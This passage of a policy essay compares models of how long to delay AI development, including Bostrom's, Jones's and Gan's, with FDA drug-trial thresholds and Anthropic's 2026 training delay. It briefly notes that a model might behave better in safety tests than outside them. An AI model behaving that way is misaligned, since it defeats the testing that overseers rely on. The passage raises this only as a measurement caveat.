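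There was little apparent misuse of GPT-2 between February and November 2019, but few people could use the full model then, so this can't show whether withholding it prevented harm or the model was not very dangerous. The period after November is better evidence, since anyone could download the full model, and it suggests that GPT-2 was not very dangerous. But OpenAI could not see what people did with the model on their own computers, and fake text is hard to recognise. The lack of apparent misuse also doesn't show whether the nine months helped anybody prepare, and it is even weaker evidence about whether OpenAI should have held back a stronger model.

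### Quantities that nobody has measured

The main unmeasured benefit is the number of patients who would get a treatment sooner because of general AI models. Trials can show whether an AI-discovered drug works, but not when people would have found it without AI. That date is a guess, as is the year someone would have run the decisive beta blocker trial under a less restrictive FDA.

Nobody knows how many people would attempt a serious attack with AI, or how many would give up if one company refused to help them. Researchers could learn something about how many give up by checking whether banned groups resume their attacks with other tools, but companies would have to share what they know about those groups. Repeating the laboratory trial with current models would be easier. METR estimates that the original cost $1.9 million. The forecasters expected 7% of participants with AI to succeed in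 a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030.

Nobody has measured how much safer a year's delay would make AI, because no trial can compare a world with the delay to one without it. Researchers could at least record how often models misbehave in a fixed set of tests before and after a period of safety work, but a model might behave better in the tests without being safer outside them.

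## Models that weigh AI catastrophe against the cost of delay

Anyone who wants to decide now how long to delay AI has to assume how much safety each year of delay would add. A few philosophers and economists have built models that state this assumption explicitly and weigh the harm a delay might prevent against the benefit it would forgo. Readers who disagree with an assumption can change it and see how the result changes.

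### Forty years or 1,400

The simplest model comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He supposes that the world must launch superintelligence immediately or never, and he counts only people alive today. Without superintelligence they would live another 40 years on average, since world life expectancy is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30. If the launch succeeds, he assumes that medicine will hold everyone's annual risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it fails, everybody dies at once. With x as the chance of failure, launching raises life expectancy if

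(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true whenever x is below about 97%.

If superintelligence added only 20 years, the condition would be (1 − x) × 60 > 40, and the highest worthwhile risk would be 33%. If it added five years, the limit would be 11%. A better life counts in the same way as a longer one. If people lived 60 more years, each worth twice as much as a year now, the limit would be 67%.

### Waiting for safer AI

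People could also launch later, after more safety research. In Bostrom's next model, everyone faces a constant annual death rate m₀ before the launch (1/40) and m₁ after a successful one (1/1,400), while safety work shrinks the risk of failure at a rate r. Waiting costs the people who die in the meantime their chance of a very long life, and it improves the odds for everyone else. The two effects balance when the risk has fallen to

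(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

so the best time to launch is when the risk reaches that level, or immediately if it is already lower. If safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, the level is about 19%. These are some of the best delays in the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

| Share of the risk removed each year | Risk now 5% | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 80% |
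|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | none | none | 14.3 years |
| 10% | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Most of the delays are modest. When safety work is fast, the risk soon falls far enough to proceed, and when it is very slow, waiting reduces the risk too little to justify the deaths that occur in the meantime. Long waits are justified only when the risk is high and safety work progresses at a moderate pace.

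The best delay for a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year changes as Bostrom adds assumptions. Discounting future years of life by 3% a year lengthens it from eight months to 2.6 years, because the distant centuries then count for little. If life after the launch is also twice as good, the best delay is zero. If, in addition, people value each extra year of life somewhat less than the one before, it is 1.1 years. Under the same three assumptions, the best delay for a 50% risk that falls by only 1% a year is 4.4 years, and the launch then has a 48% chance of killing everyone.

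Bostrom also thinks that safety research will go fastest once researchers can study the finished system. In one scenario, that system exists today, and safety work reduces risk at 70% a year for the first few months, then 25% a year for a year, then 5%. The best pause for a system with a 50% chance of failure is then 1.3 years, which removes nearly half of the risk. Under the phrase "swift to harbor, slow to berth", he advises developers to reach the capability quickly and pause before using it widely.

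Assuming a constant death rate makes delay look much more harmful than it is. A rate of 1 in 40 (2.5%) a year gives the right average life expectancy, but it implies that about 200 million of the world's 8 billion people will die next year, when about 60 million will. Most people alive are young or middle-aged and will die decades from now. The best launch date depends on the death rate at the time of launch, and using 0.75% instead of 2.5% lowers the launch level from 19% to about 6%. For a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year, the best delay then grows from eight months to about ten years, even allowing for the ageing of the people now alive. If safety work removes 50% of the risk each year, the best delay grows less, from 2.6 years to a little over four.

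### Objections to Bostrom's count

Häggström objects in *Full speed ahead!* that the calculation ignores future generations, whose importance Bostrom's earlier work stressed. Bostrom replied in the discussion under *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that he would not argue that counting only existing people is right. He thinks it may be one part of a more plausible view, and that it is useful to work out each part separately.

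The best length of delay depends heavily on which costs of delay a model counts. A 2021 model by Damon Binder, which Bostrom cites, weighs the risk from AI only against other threats to humanity as a whole. If those threats have a 0.1% chance of ending humanity each year, and the risk from AI starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the best delay is 29 years, compared with eight months in Bostrom's model.

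The 1,400-year figure also has the largest effect on the go-or-never calculation. Even if a successful launch had only a one-in-ten chance of bringing such long lives, and otherwise left life expectancy at 40 years, the highest worthwhile risk would still be 77%. A skeptic who wants to avoid the conclusion that a high risk is worthwhile therefore has to consider such long lives very unlikely or reject averaging over the possible outcomes. Bostrom accepts that few people would flip a coin between doubling their remaining life and dying now, so he lets extra years lose value. But he takes the rate at which they do so from health economics, where people choose between ordinary lifespans, and nobody knows whether it applies to a choice involving centuries.

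Häggström expects that the average person would not accept even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse for a chance to live to 1,000. He has no survey to support this, but he is probably right that most people would refuse the odds in Bostrom's tables. In the simple model, someone who refuses a 1% risk must think that 1,400 years of life are hardly better than 40. More likely, such people care about things the model omits, including whether humanity outlives them.

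Other readers point out that medicine might extend lives without superintelligence. If medicine offered an even chance of reaching 1,400 years, people would expect 720 years without a launch, and the highest worthwhile risk would fall from 97% to 49%. Bostrom does consider a sharp fall in deaths before the launch. If the finished system existed today and carried a 50% risk, such a fall would lengthen the best pause from 1.3 years to 6.3, or to 14.9 with a lower discount rate. But he does not estimate how likely the breakthrough is or include that chance in his main results.

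Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to risky heart surgery on a patient who would otherwise die. A patient who consents to surgery risks only their own life, whereas a launch would impose the risk on everybody, including those with the least to gain. If superintelligence added 20 years to every life, a 25-year-old who expects another 50 years should accept a risk of death of up to 29%, while an 85-year-old who expects six should accept up to 77%. Bostrom recognizes this conflict, and argues that giving priority to the worst-off favours an earlier launch because the old, sick and poor have less to lose. Häggström thinks developers should have the consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population, and objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. Bostrom has answered a similar complaint by saying that he is analysing the trade-off, which can inform whoever makes the decision.

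Bostrom writes in a footnote that the probability of doom can also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. Killing 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years would then be as good as a 97% chance of killing everyone. One reader called the first plan horrible and the second worse, since survivors of the first could at least rebuild. Bostrom replied that 97% marks the point where a launch stops raising life expectancy, and that he never meant it as an acceptable risk. He added that killing people by lottery may differ morally from letting a technology go ahead, the distinction most students drew in the tennis story. That seems a fair defence of the model, but it means that a higher life expectancy is not enough to justify a launch.

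### When growth is the benefit

The economist Charles Jones weighs extinction against economic growth in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). In his model, a planner chooses how many years to run an AI that speeds up growth but has a constant annual chance of causing extinction. According to Bostrom's summary, the best number of years depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer.

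A simplified version with round numbers shows why. Suppose the AI raises consumption by 10% a year and has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone, and people value a year of life at six times what they consume in it. Another year of AI raises all future consumption by 10%, but the 1% chance of losing every future year is as bad as losing 6% of future consumption. The gain is larger, so the planner should continue. As people get richer, they value another 10% less and staying alive more, and the planner should stop when a year of life is worth ten times what they consume in it.

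If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to people's well-being, that point comes after 40 years, when people are 55 times as rich and have run a 33% total risk of extinction. If each doubling adds only half as much as the last, it comes after four and a half years, when people are 57% richer and have run a total risk of 4.4%. The acceptable risk differs more than sevenfold for the same AI because of the assumption about how much well-being people gain from consuming more.

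If AI also reduces deaths, the tolerable risk in Jones's model becomes much larger. People who already have plenty may gain little from more possessions, but they would still gain a lot from another healthy decade. This helps explain why Bostrom's limits on tolerable risk are so high, since nearly all the benefit in his model consists of extra years of life.

According to Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), Jones asks in a 2025 paper how much to spend on reducing AI risk and, at the end, whether a tax on AI chips should fund safety research. If a life is valued at $7.9 million, as in the German nuclear study, removing a 1% chance of death would be worth $79,000 per person. That is an upper limit on sensible spending, because the right amount also depends on how much risk each dollar removes, which nobody knows.

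### When waiting brings information

In Bostrom's model, delays are worthwhile mainly because research makes AI safer. *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, a 2024 paper by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, models a society that learns about a technology's dangers over time, and finds that the best policy is to adopt the technology gradually.

In an example with invented numbers, a technology has a 20% chance of being dangerous, and researchers will learn in a year whether it is, whether or not anyone uses it. If it is safe, it brings $10 billion a year for 20 years in each industry that adopts it. If it is dangerous, it brings no benefits and does irreversible damage of $20 billion in the first industry and $200 billion in the second.

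| | Adopt now | Wait a year |
|---|---|---|
| First industry | $156 billion | $152 billion |
| Second industry | $120 billion | $152 billion |

The first industry should start now and the second should wait. If nobody expected to learn anything more, the second should start now too, because $120 billion is better than nothing. So a regulator can delay the second industry without believing that the technology is probably harmful, because waiting provides information and costs less than the damage it might avoid.

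The argument depends on what Koh and Sanguanmoo call learning by waiting. The economist Joshua Gans found in 2025 that learning from adoption generally favours faster adoption. A regulator would have to judge how much of AI's danger will show up in laboratory tests and how much will appear only in wide use.

### A ceiling on danger and a limit on delay

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the economist Li Gan studies a regulator who promises to cap the risk of catastrophe in any month. The regulator also promises to limit how late any advance in AI may arrive, so that a rival does not overtake. In the paper, a laboratory divides its computing power among customers, research that makes AI more capable, and safety research. Danger rises with capability, and safety knowledge reduces the danger of every later AI model.

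The numbers come mostly from judgments by the AI Futures Project, Lifland's forecasting group. At full speed, AI takes 18 months to go from automating all software engineering to outperforming top experts at virtually everything, with a 75% chance that humans permanently lose control. In the scenario, the ceiling is about 4.9% a month for three leading companies combined, and the deadline allows 12 months of delay.

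Gan first asks whether anyone could keep both promises. Without safety knowledge, the final model would be 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so research would have to halve the danger almost six times. In the scenario, each halving takes 2.9 months if all computing power goes to safety, so the work would take about 17 of the regulator's 30 months. If safety research were less than about 57% as productive as the scenario assumes, it would take more than 30 months, and the regulator could not keep both promises under any rule.

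One workable rule is to spend the first year entirely on safety and then follow the original development path a year late. Computing power quadruples during that year, so the laboratory can repeat the path with an eighth of its computing power instead of half and put the rest into safety. This works if safety research is at least 69% as productive as assumed. At 69%, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed in the main scenario. Customers get nothing for 30 months and lose 13% of the value of their AI services over five years. If the regulator could be sure that safety research was at least as productive as assumed, a milder rule would keep both promises with a loss of 4.1%.

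These results depend on the productivity of safety research, which nobody has measured. Gan estimates it from another of the forecasters' judgments, that strict regulation would cut the risk from 75% to about 40%. He treats that regulation as a 12-month pause, which implies that a month of ordinary safety research removes 8.3% of all later danger. He also assumes that what researchers learn from weak models makes stronger ones safer. If half of that knowledge became useless as AI advanced, the rule of spending the first year on safety would hold only if research were more productive than the scenario assumes.

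If safety research achieved nothing, slowing down could increase the danger, because a slower laboratory spends longer operating each dangerous model. In the scenario, a permanent limit on capability research would then raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. A year's pause at the start would lower it by nearly five points, because the laboratory would have more computing power afterwards and would spend less time at the dangerous stages. This result holds only if the risk of each advance grows no faster than the speed at which developers make it.

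Gan reports the lost services and the avoided risk separately, and leaves regulators to decide whether one is worth the other. That is sensible, but it means that a patient who dies because a cure came late counts only as a customer with fewer AI services. The trade-off also changes if the danger is smaller. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed were 10% and the ceiling were lowered in proportion, losing the same 13% of services would cut the risk from 10% to less than 1%.

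Gan's companion paper considers a rule with no delay, which moves computing power from customers to safety and leaves capability research alone. Customers lose 11.5% of the services they would have had during the 18 months, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14%. Whether the computing power should come from customers or from capability research depends partly on how a laboratory already uses it. Taking more from capability research becomes the smaller loss when that research uses more than about 64% of the total. According to one laboratory's 2026 accounts, at least 73% of its spending on computing went to uses other than serving paying customers. This figure is one of the few inputs in any of these models that comes from actual records.

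### Which inputs decide the answers

All four models make the prevented harm and the forgone benefit explicit, but measure neither. Their results differ partly because they include different benefits.

| Model | What delay costs | Inputs that decide the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Years of life for people now alive | Length of life after success; speed of safety progress; death rate before launch; whether future people count |
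| Jones | Growth in consumption | How fast extra consumption loses value; annual risk of extinction; effect on death rates |
| Acemoglu and Lensman | Gains from earlier adoption | Whether evidence arrives without use; size of the damage and whether anyone can undo it |
| Gan | AI services to customers | Productivity of safety research; how close the rival is |

Evidence could settle some of these inputs, including the death rate and, with more difficulty, the productivity of safety research, but not whether future people count or how much a year of life is worth to someone who is already rich. People who agreed on every fact could therefore still choose delays that differ by decades.

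Bostrom's model and Gan's both include the productivity of safety research, so they can be compared. Gan's figure of 8.3% a month is about 64% a year, between the two fastest rates in the table of delays. With that rate and a 75% starting risk, Bostrom's formula gives a delay of about 3.4 years. Gan's model allows one year because its regulator faces a rival, which Bostrom's formula leaves out. The forecasters estimate that the leading country is four to eight months ahead, and that its closest rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. If the rival were three years behind, or had also agreed to slow down, Gan's regulator could wait as long as Bostrom's formula suggests.

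## Methods that count both kinds of error in the same account

The models of AI timing weigh both kinds of error, but most of their inputs are guesses. Drug regulators have better data, because they know roughly how many people have each disease and how badly it affects them. Montazerhodjat and Lo used this kind of data to work out how strict a drug trial should be if harm from wrongly refusing a drug counted as much as equal harm from wrongly approving one.

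### The best threshold for a drug trial

Luck can make a useless drug look good in a trial. Statisticians usually set the pass mark so that a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of reaching it, whether the patients have months to live or a mild complaint. The FDA is stricter in practice, because it usually wants two successful trials, and a useless drug would pass both only about once in 1,600 attempts. Montazerhodjat and Lo instead look for the pass mark that minimises the expected harm per patient, which is

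(1 − p) × c₁ × α + p × c₂ × β

Here p is the chance that the drug works, α is the chance that a useless drug passes, and β is the chance that a working drug fails. The harm from taking a useless drug with side effects is c₁, and the harm from going without a working one is c₂, both on a scale from 0 (no harm) to 1 (death). For c₂, Montazerhodjat and Lo add a disease's annual deaths to the years its patients spend disabled, weighted by severity, and divide by the number of patients. This gives 0.71 for pancreatic cancer and 0.05 for diabetes. For c₁ they use 0.07 for every disease, the value the same measure gives for the side effects of medical treatment in general. They set p at 50%.

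The best pass mark, in standard errors above zero, is

d/2 − ln(R)/d

where d is the average score of a working drug and R is pc₂/((1 − p)c₁), the harm from missing a good drug relative to the harm from approving a bad one. If the two harms are equal, the pass mark falls halfway between the average scores of a useless drug and a working one. For pancreatic cancer d is 2.83 and R is about 10, so the pass mark drops from 1.42 to about 0.6, compared with the customary 1.96.

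A larger trial makes both kinds of error less likely, but it exposes more people to a drug that may be useless and delays a good one for everyone else. Montazerhodjat and Lo therefore choose the trial size and the approval threshold together. Their inputs give the following results for two diseases, with the same trial size at both thresholds.

| | Pancreatic cancer | Diabetes |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in each arm of the trial | 1,027 | 2,387 |
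| Best chance of passing a useless drug | 27.9% | 1.3% |
| Chance of missing a working drug at the customary 2.5% | 19% | 0.9% |
| Chance of missing a working drug at the best threshold | 1.2% | 1.8% |
| Expected harm per 1,000 patients at 2.5% | 69 | 1.1 |
| Expected harm per 1,000 patients at the best threshold | 14 | 0.9 |

For pancreatic cancer, the customary threshold causes about five times as much harm as the best threshold, nearly all of it by missing drugs that work. For diabetes, the customary threshold is slightly too lax, and correcting it would remove about a sixth of the harm.

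Counting both kinds of error fairly therefore does not always favour speed. Montazerhodjat and Lo analyse 25 diseases, and the five that call for a threshold stricter than 2.5% (diabetes, chronic lung disease, chronic kidney disease, breast cancer and prostate cancer) account for about three-quarters of all the cases. The customary test, with a 90% chance of detecting a working drug, would be the best choice for a disease with about 17,500 American patients and a severity of 0.02, which is milder than any of the 25.

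### What the calculation assumes

The formula is standard, so the results depend on its inputs. The paper assumes that a working drug removes the whole burden of the disease, but few drugs for pancreatic cancer do. If a working drug removed a tenth of the burden, the same formula would give a threshold of about 3.6% instead of 27.9%. The harm from side effects might also be smaller, since a patient with months to live has less time to suffer them, but the model uses the same figure for everyone.

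The chance that a drug works matters almost as much. Montazerhodjat and Lo report that raising it from 50% to 60% would raise the pancreatic threshold to 51.2%, so a drug could pass even if it did very slightly worse than the placebo. Lowering it to 40% would cut the threshold to about 17.5%. A later revision, written with Leah Isakov, gives ranges of 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer, but these are much narrower than the ranges that uncertainty about whether a drug works would produce.

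Companies would also respond to a new threshold. *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science* (2023) models a company that earns money from an approved drug even if the drug is useless, and puts the cost of final-stage trials at a conservative $50 million. With one trial and a 2.5% threshold, testing a drug the company knew to be useless would pay only if approval were worth more than $2 billion. At 27.9%, approval would need to be worth only about $180 million. The number of useless drugs in trials would then rise, p would fall, and 27.9% would no longer be the best threshold. *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (2025) argues that a good threshold keeps companies with ineffective drugs from applying. A regulator would have to work out the threshold and the companies' response together.

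The model also includes only two kinds of drug, those that work and those that are useless and have side effects. Rezulin and Vioxx fit neither group because they worked but also killed people.

### The FDA's draft guidance

In January 2026 the FDA issued draft guidance on Bayesian trials, which combine a trial's results with what researchers already knew about the drug (the prior). *FDA Draft Guidance for the Use of Bayesian Methods in Clinical Trials* (Gelman, van Zwet and Więcek, 2026) reports that the agency no longer insists on a fixed Type I error rate when the prior contains real information, though it still does when the prior contains none. The change matters because a trial that keeps strictly to the old error rate typically gains no statistical power from outside evidence, as *Power gains by using external information in clinical trials* explains.

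The guidance lets companies propose other criteria for success, including ones based on risks and benefits, so a company could now argue for something like the pancreatic threshold. But it contains no instruction for the agency to vary its thresholds with the severity of a disease. Companies could also choose optimistic priors, and the jump from 27.9% to 51.2% shows how much one could help them. Gelman and colleagues recommend that companies state the prior clearly, that reviewers be able to see how much it affects the result, and that both sides agree on the criteria for success in advance. They also cite a survey of 912 applications in which some drugs won approval on a second review because officials reinterpreted the old evidence. A written prior would make such reinterpretations easier to see.

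### Tools for decisions with less data

Most decisions about technology come with much less data than a drug trial, but officials can still record both kinds of error. The record should start with the default, meaning the situation the decision is compared with. Germany's nuclear phase-out appears to cause deaths if the default is that the reactors keep running, and to remove a danger if the default is a country without them. If analysts state their default and repeat the calculation with the one opponents would choose, it is harder for either side to win the argument just by choosing a default.

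Officials should also forecast, before a measure starts, what they expect to happen with it and without it. Drug researchers sometimes do this when they cannot have a comparison group. *Threshold‐crossing* describes using earlier patients' records to estimate how people would fare without a new drug, and requiring the drug to beat that estimate by a set margin. A larger margin makes wrong approvals rarer but wrong refusals more common, so the trade-off between the two errors remains, but at least everybody knows the forecast before the results arrive.

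A real comparison group is better when one is feasible. A government that plans to strengthen 100 levees but cannot do all the work in one year could choose the order at random. The places still waiting would show what happens without the work. With this kind of random ordering, Healy and Malhotra would have needed much less statistical adjustment.

Near misses need a reporting system because the people who know about them have reasons to keep quiet. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain while approaching Washington's Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United crew had misread the same approach and barely cleared the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots never heard about it. In 1976 the Federal Aviation Administration and NASA set up a system in which NASA collects reports, removes the names and passes on the lessons. Pilots who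 report an honest mistake get some protection from penalties. Because reporting is voluntary, the number of reports does not measure how dangerous flying is, but the reports do reveal hazards before they kill anyone.

Refusals deserve the same scrutiny as approvals. Each year the FDA could choose some refused drugs at random and estimate what patients lost, using the method it uses for withdrawn drugs. This would test Viscusi and Zeckhauser's claim that the agency worries too much about wrong approvals. The FDA took a step towards this in 2025, when it began publishing the letters that explain its refusals. Without routine checks, attention goes to the refusals that powerful companies complain about. In February 2026 the agency refused to review Moderna's mRNA flu vaccine, then reversed its decision within about a week. A small company's drug might not get a second look so quickly. Even routine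 checks would miss drugs that nobody developed.

An expiry date forces someone to review a rule. The user-fee law for drug reviews lapses every five years unless Congress renews it, and in the third version Congress removed the ban on spending fees to monitor drugs after approval. But an expiry date also means the rule ends by default, which is dangerous when a precaution works, because the evidence for renewing it may be that nothing happened. Whoever sets the date should also write down what findings would justify renewal, which is a version of Russell Alexander's question.

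### Anthropic's two delays

These tools can be tried on a decision Anthropic announced on November 30, 2026. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the company moved the start of pretraining, the first stage of building its next model, from November to January. It wanted time to improve its security and the model's alignment, meaning how well the model's behaviour matches what people intend, and will wait longer if it is not satisfied by January. Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training any new model that advances the frontier before using it for research on better models. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

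Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project estimate that the six-week training delay alone will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though they think this is slightly too low. The effect is so small because Anthropic's other research continues, and improvements found in the meantime will go into the model when training starts. The 14-day wait has a larger effect if Anthropic keeps it up. In Lifland and colleagues' model, it then delays the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

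Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The delays add up because each new AI model has to wait, but research continues with the previous one, which is only slightly worse. The two estimates agree, but this is weak evidence because both come from the same group's model.

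The deaths in this account are upper limits, which assume as before that AI would otherwise have abolished death on arrival.

| Entry | Six-week training delay | 14-day wait, if Anthropic keeps it | How well known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length and purpose | At least six weeks, for security and alignment | 14 days for each new frontier model | Known, on the company's word |
| Postponement of powerful AI | 2–3 days | About 2–5 weeks | Estimated from one model |
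| Deaths from later cures | At most 490,000 | At most 6 million | Upper limit, probably far too high |
| Fall in extinction risk that would justify those deaths | 0.006 percentage points | 0.08 percentage points | Calculated from the row above |
| Actual fall in risk | Unknown | Unknown | No published estimate |
| Cost to Anthropic | Unknown | Unknown | Anthropic could estimate it |

Even on the assumption least favourable to delay, these steps would need to reduce the risk of extinction only very slightly to be worthwhile. If six weeks of work makes the model much harder to steal, the delay looks worthwhile, because dangerous capabilities arrive almost as soon and the safety work still gets done. Critics who want far more time are right that two or three days is not a meaningful slowdown of AI. A reader commenting on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym,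 2026) says that Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety. That could matter more than either delay and should be counted too.

Anthropic has taken a precaution if the default is a November start, but if the default is the pause that Häggström wants, it has decided to train a more powerful model in January. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, so investors did not punish the company for the delay, but it had gone public only 11 days earlier and other news may have moved the price.

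Anthropic could fill in some of the missing entries. Before January, it could publish which security and alignment tests the model has to pass, so that outsiders could tell whether the extra weeks achieved anything. For each new model, it could record every fault testers find and when. If most of the faults found within 90 days turn up in the first 14, a short wait is nearly enough. If they keep appearing, 14 days is too short, and Amodei's proposed legal minimum of 60 to 90 days looks better. The evaluators Anthropic has given access could check this record and list the research the wait delayed. Since Anthropic calls the wait an experiment, it should set an end date and publish the result.

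Outsiders also need to know that the wait took place. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) proposes that developers send an auditor a digital fingerprint of each version of a model, then use that version only for safety tests for a set number of days afterward. The auditor could grant an exception in an emergency, such as when only the new model can stop a harmful one. The wait could grow from 10 days to as many as 90, because some faults take longer to appear in more capable models. METR found that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, so a wait of fixed length has to cover more new ability each time.

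### Objections to a single account

The numbers in such an account may be biased as well as uncertain. In *The Cost-Benefit Fallacy* (2021), Bent Flyvbjerg and Dirk Bester compared forecasts with results for about 2,000 public projects, including dams, railways and roads. On average, the projects cost more than forecast and delivered less. These errors compound, so a project that costs 40% more and delivers 10% less than forecast has a benefit-cost ratio 36% below the forecast. Flyvbjerg and Bester recommend keeping cost-benefit analysis but correcting each forecast by the average error in similar past projects and holding forecasters accountable for their mistakes.

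Nobody can correct a forecast of superintelligence that way, because there are no past projects like it. But forecasters can be scored on smaller questions. The median forecast of the virology trial's results was about five times too high, and readers can adjust those forecasters' next predictions accordingly. Regulators should score their own forecasts too, because an agency predicting how much harm its rule will prevent has much the same motive to exaggerate as the promoter of a dam.

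Averages are also less persuasive for a catastrophe that can happen only once. The FDA approves dozens of drugs a year, so its successes with some can outweigh its mistakes with others. If a wrong decision led to human extinction, nobody would be left to benefit from the right ones. A government that accepts this could first cap the risk of catastrophe, as Gan's regulator does, and then minimise other losses within that cap. It would still need to estimate the risk to know whether it was under the cap.

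A single total also doesn't show who bears the losses. Montazerhodjat and Lo note that a dying patient may worry less about side effects than a drug company whose shareholders would pay for lawsuits. They suggest that a board of patients, doctors, companies and officials decide how much weight to give each kind of error, with the FDA still making the approval decisions. Chaudhuri, Adamson and colleagues (2023), in *Patient-Centered Clinical Trial Design for Heart Failure Devices via Bayesian Decision Analysis*, based these weights on a survey that asked patients with heart failure what risks they would accept for a longer or more active life. With 600 patients in each arm, the best threshold was 3.2%, close to the customary one. For the more cautious patients it could be below 2.5%. Device makers helped pay for the study, but the results gave little support for loosening the threshold.

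No single threshold suits both bold and cautious patients, but consent partly solves this problem in medicine. Cautious patients can decline an approved device, but bold patients cannot choose one that the regulator has refused. This is a reason, which the formula omits, to lean towards approval when patients can understand the risks. It does not apply to superintelligence, because nobody can decline the risks. It applies only partly to driverless cars, because passengers choose the risk but pedestrians do not.

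### The precautionary principle

Supporters of the precautionary principle might say that weighing both kinds of error together is the wrong approach when the danger is grave. Under the version that governments adopted at Rio de Janeiro in 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Stronger versions require a developer to prove that a technology is safe. In his FEE column, Tabarrok blamed this way of thinking for killing patients.

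The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the best-known criticism of the strong precautionary principle in *Laws of Fear* (2005). He argues that the principle forbids every option, because restrictions create dangers too. Germany's nuclear phase-out, for example, created dangers of its own. The principle seems to give clear advice only because people notice some of the dangers and overlook the others.

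Defenders of the precautionary principle reply that Sunstein has refuted a version few careful people hold. Stephen Gardiner, in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), limits the principle to cases where nobody can assign reliable probabilities, the worst outcome is unacceptable, and people care relatively little about what they could gain beyond what a safer option guarantees. Daniel Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015), adds a consistency test, which a precaution fails if the principle that recommends it would also forbid it because of the harm it might do. Sunstein himself accepts a narrower principle for catastrophes.

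These replies answer the charge of paralysis, but applying their conditions still requires much of the same weighing of harms against forgone benefits. Gardiner's third condition is the hardest to meet for AI, because someone with a fatal disease cares greatly about a possible cure. Steel's test requires an estimate of what the precaution itself might do. A delay of a few days or weeks passes easily, since nobody has described a way for it to cause a catastrophe. A long halt by one country might fail if it let a more reckless rival take the lead, and a worldwide ban might fail if it became permanent and people counted the loss of every future cure as an irreversible harm.
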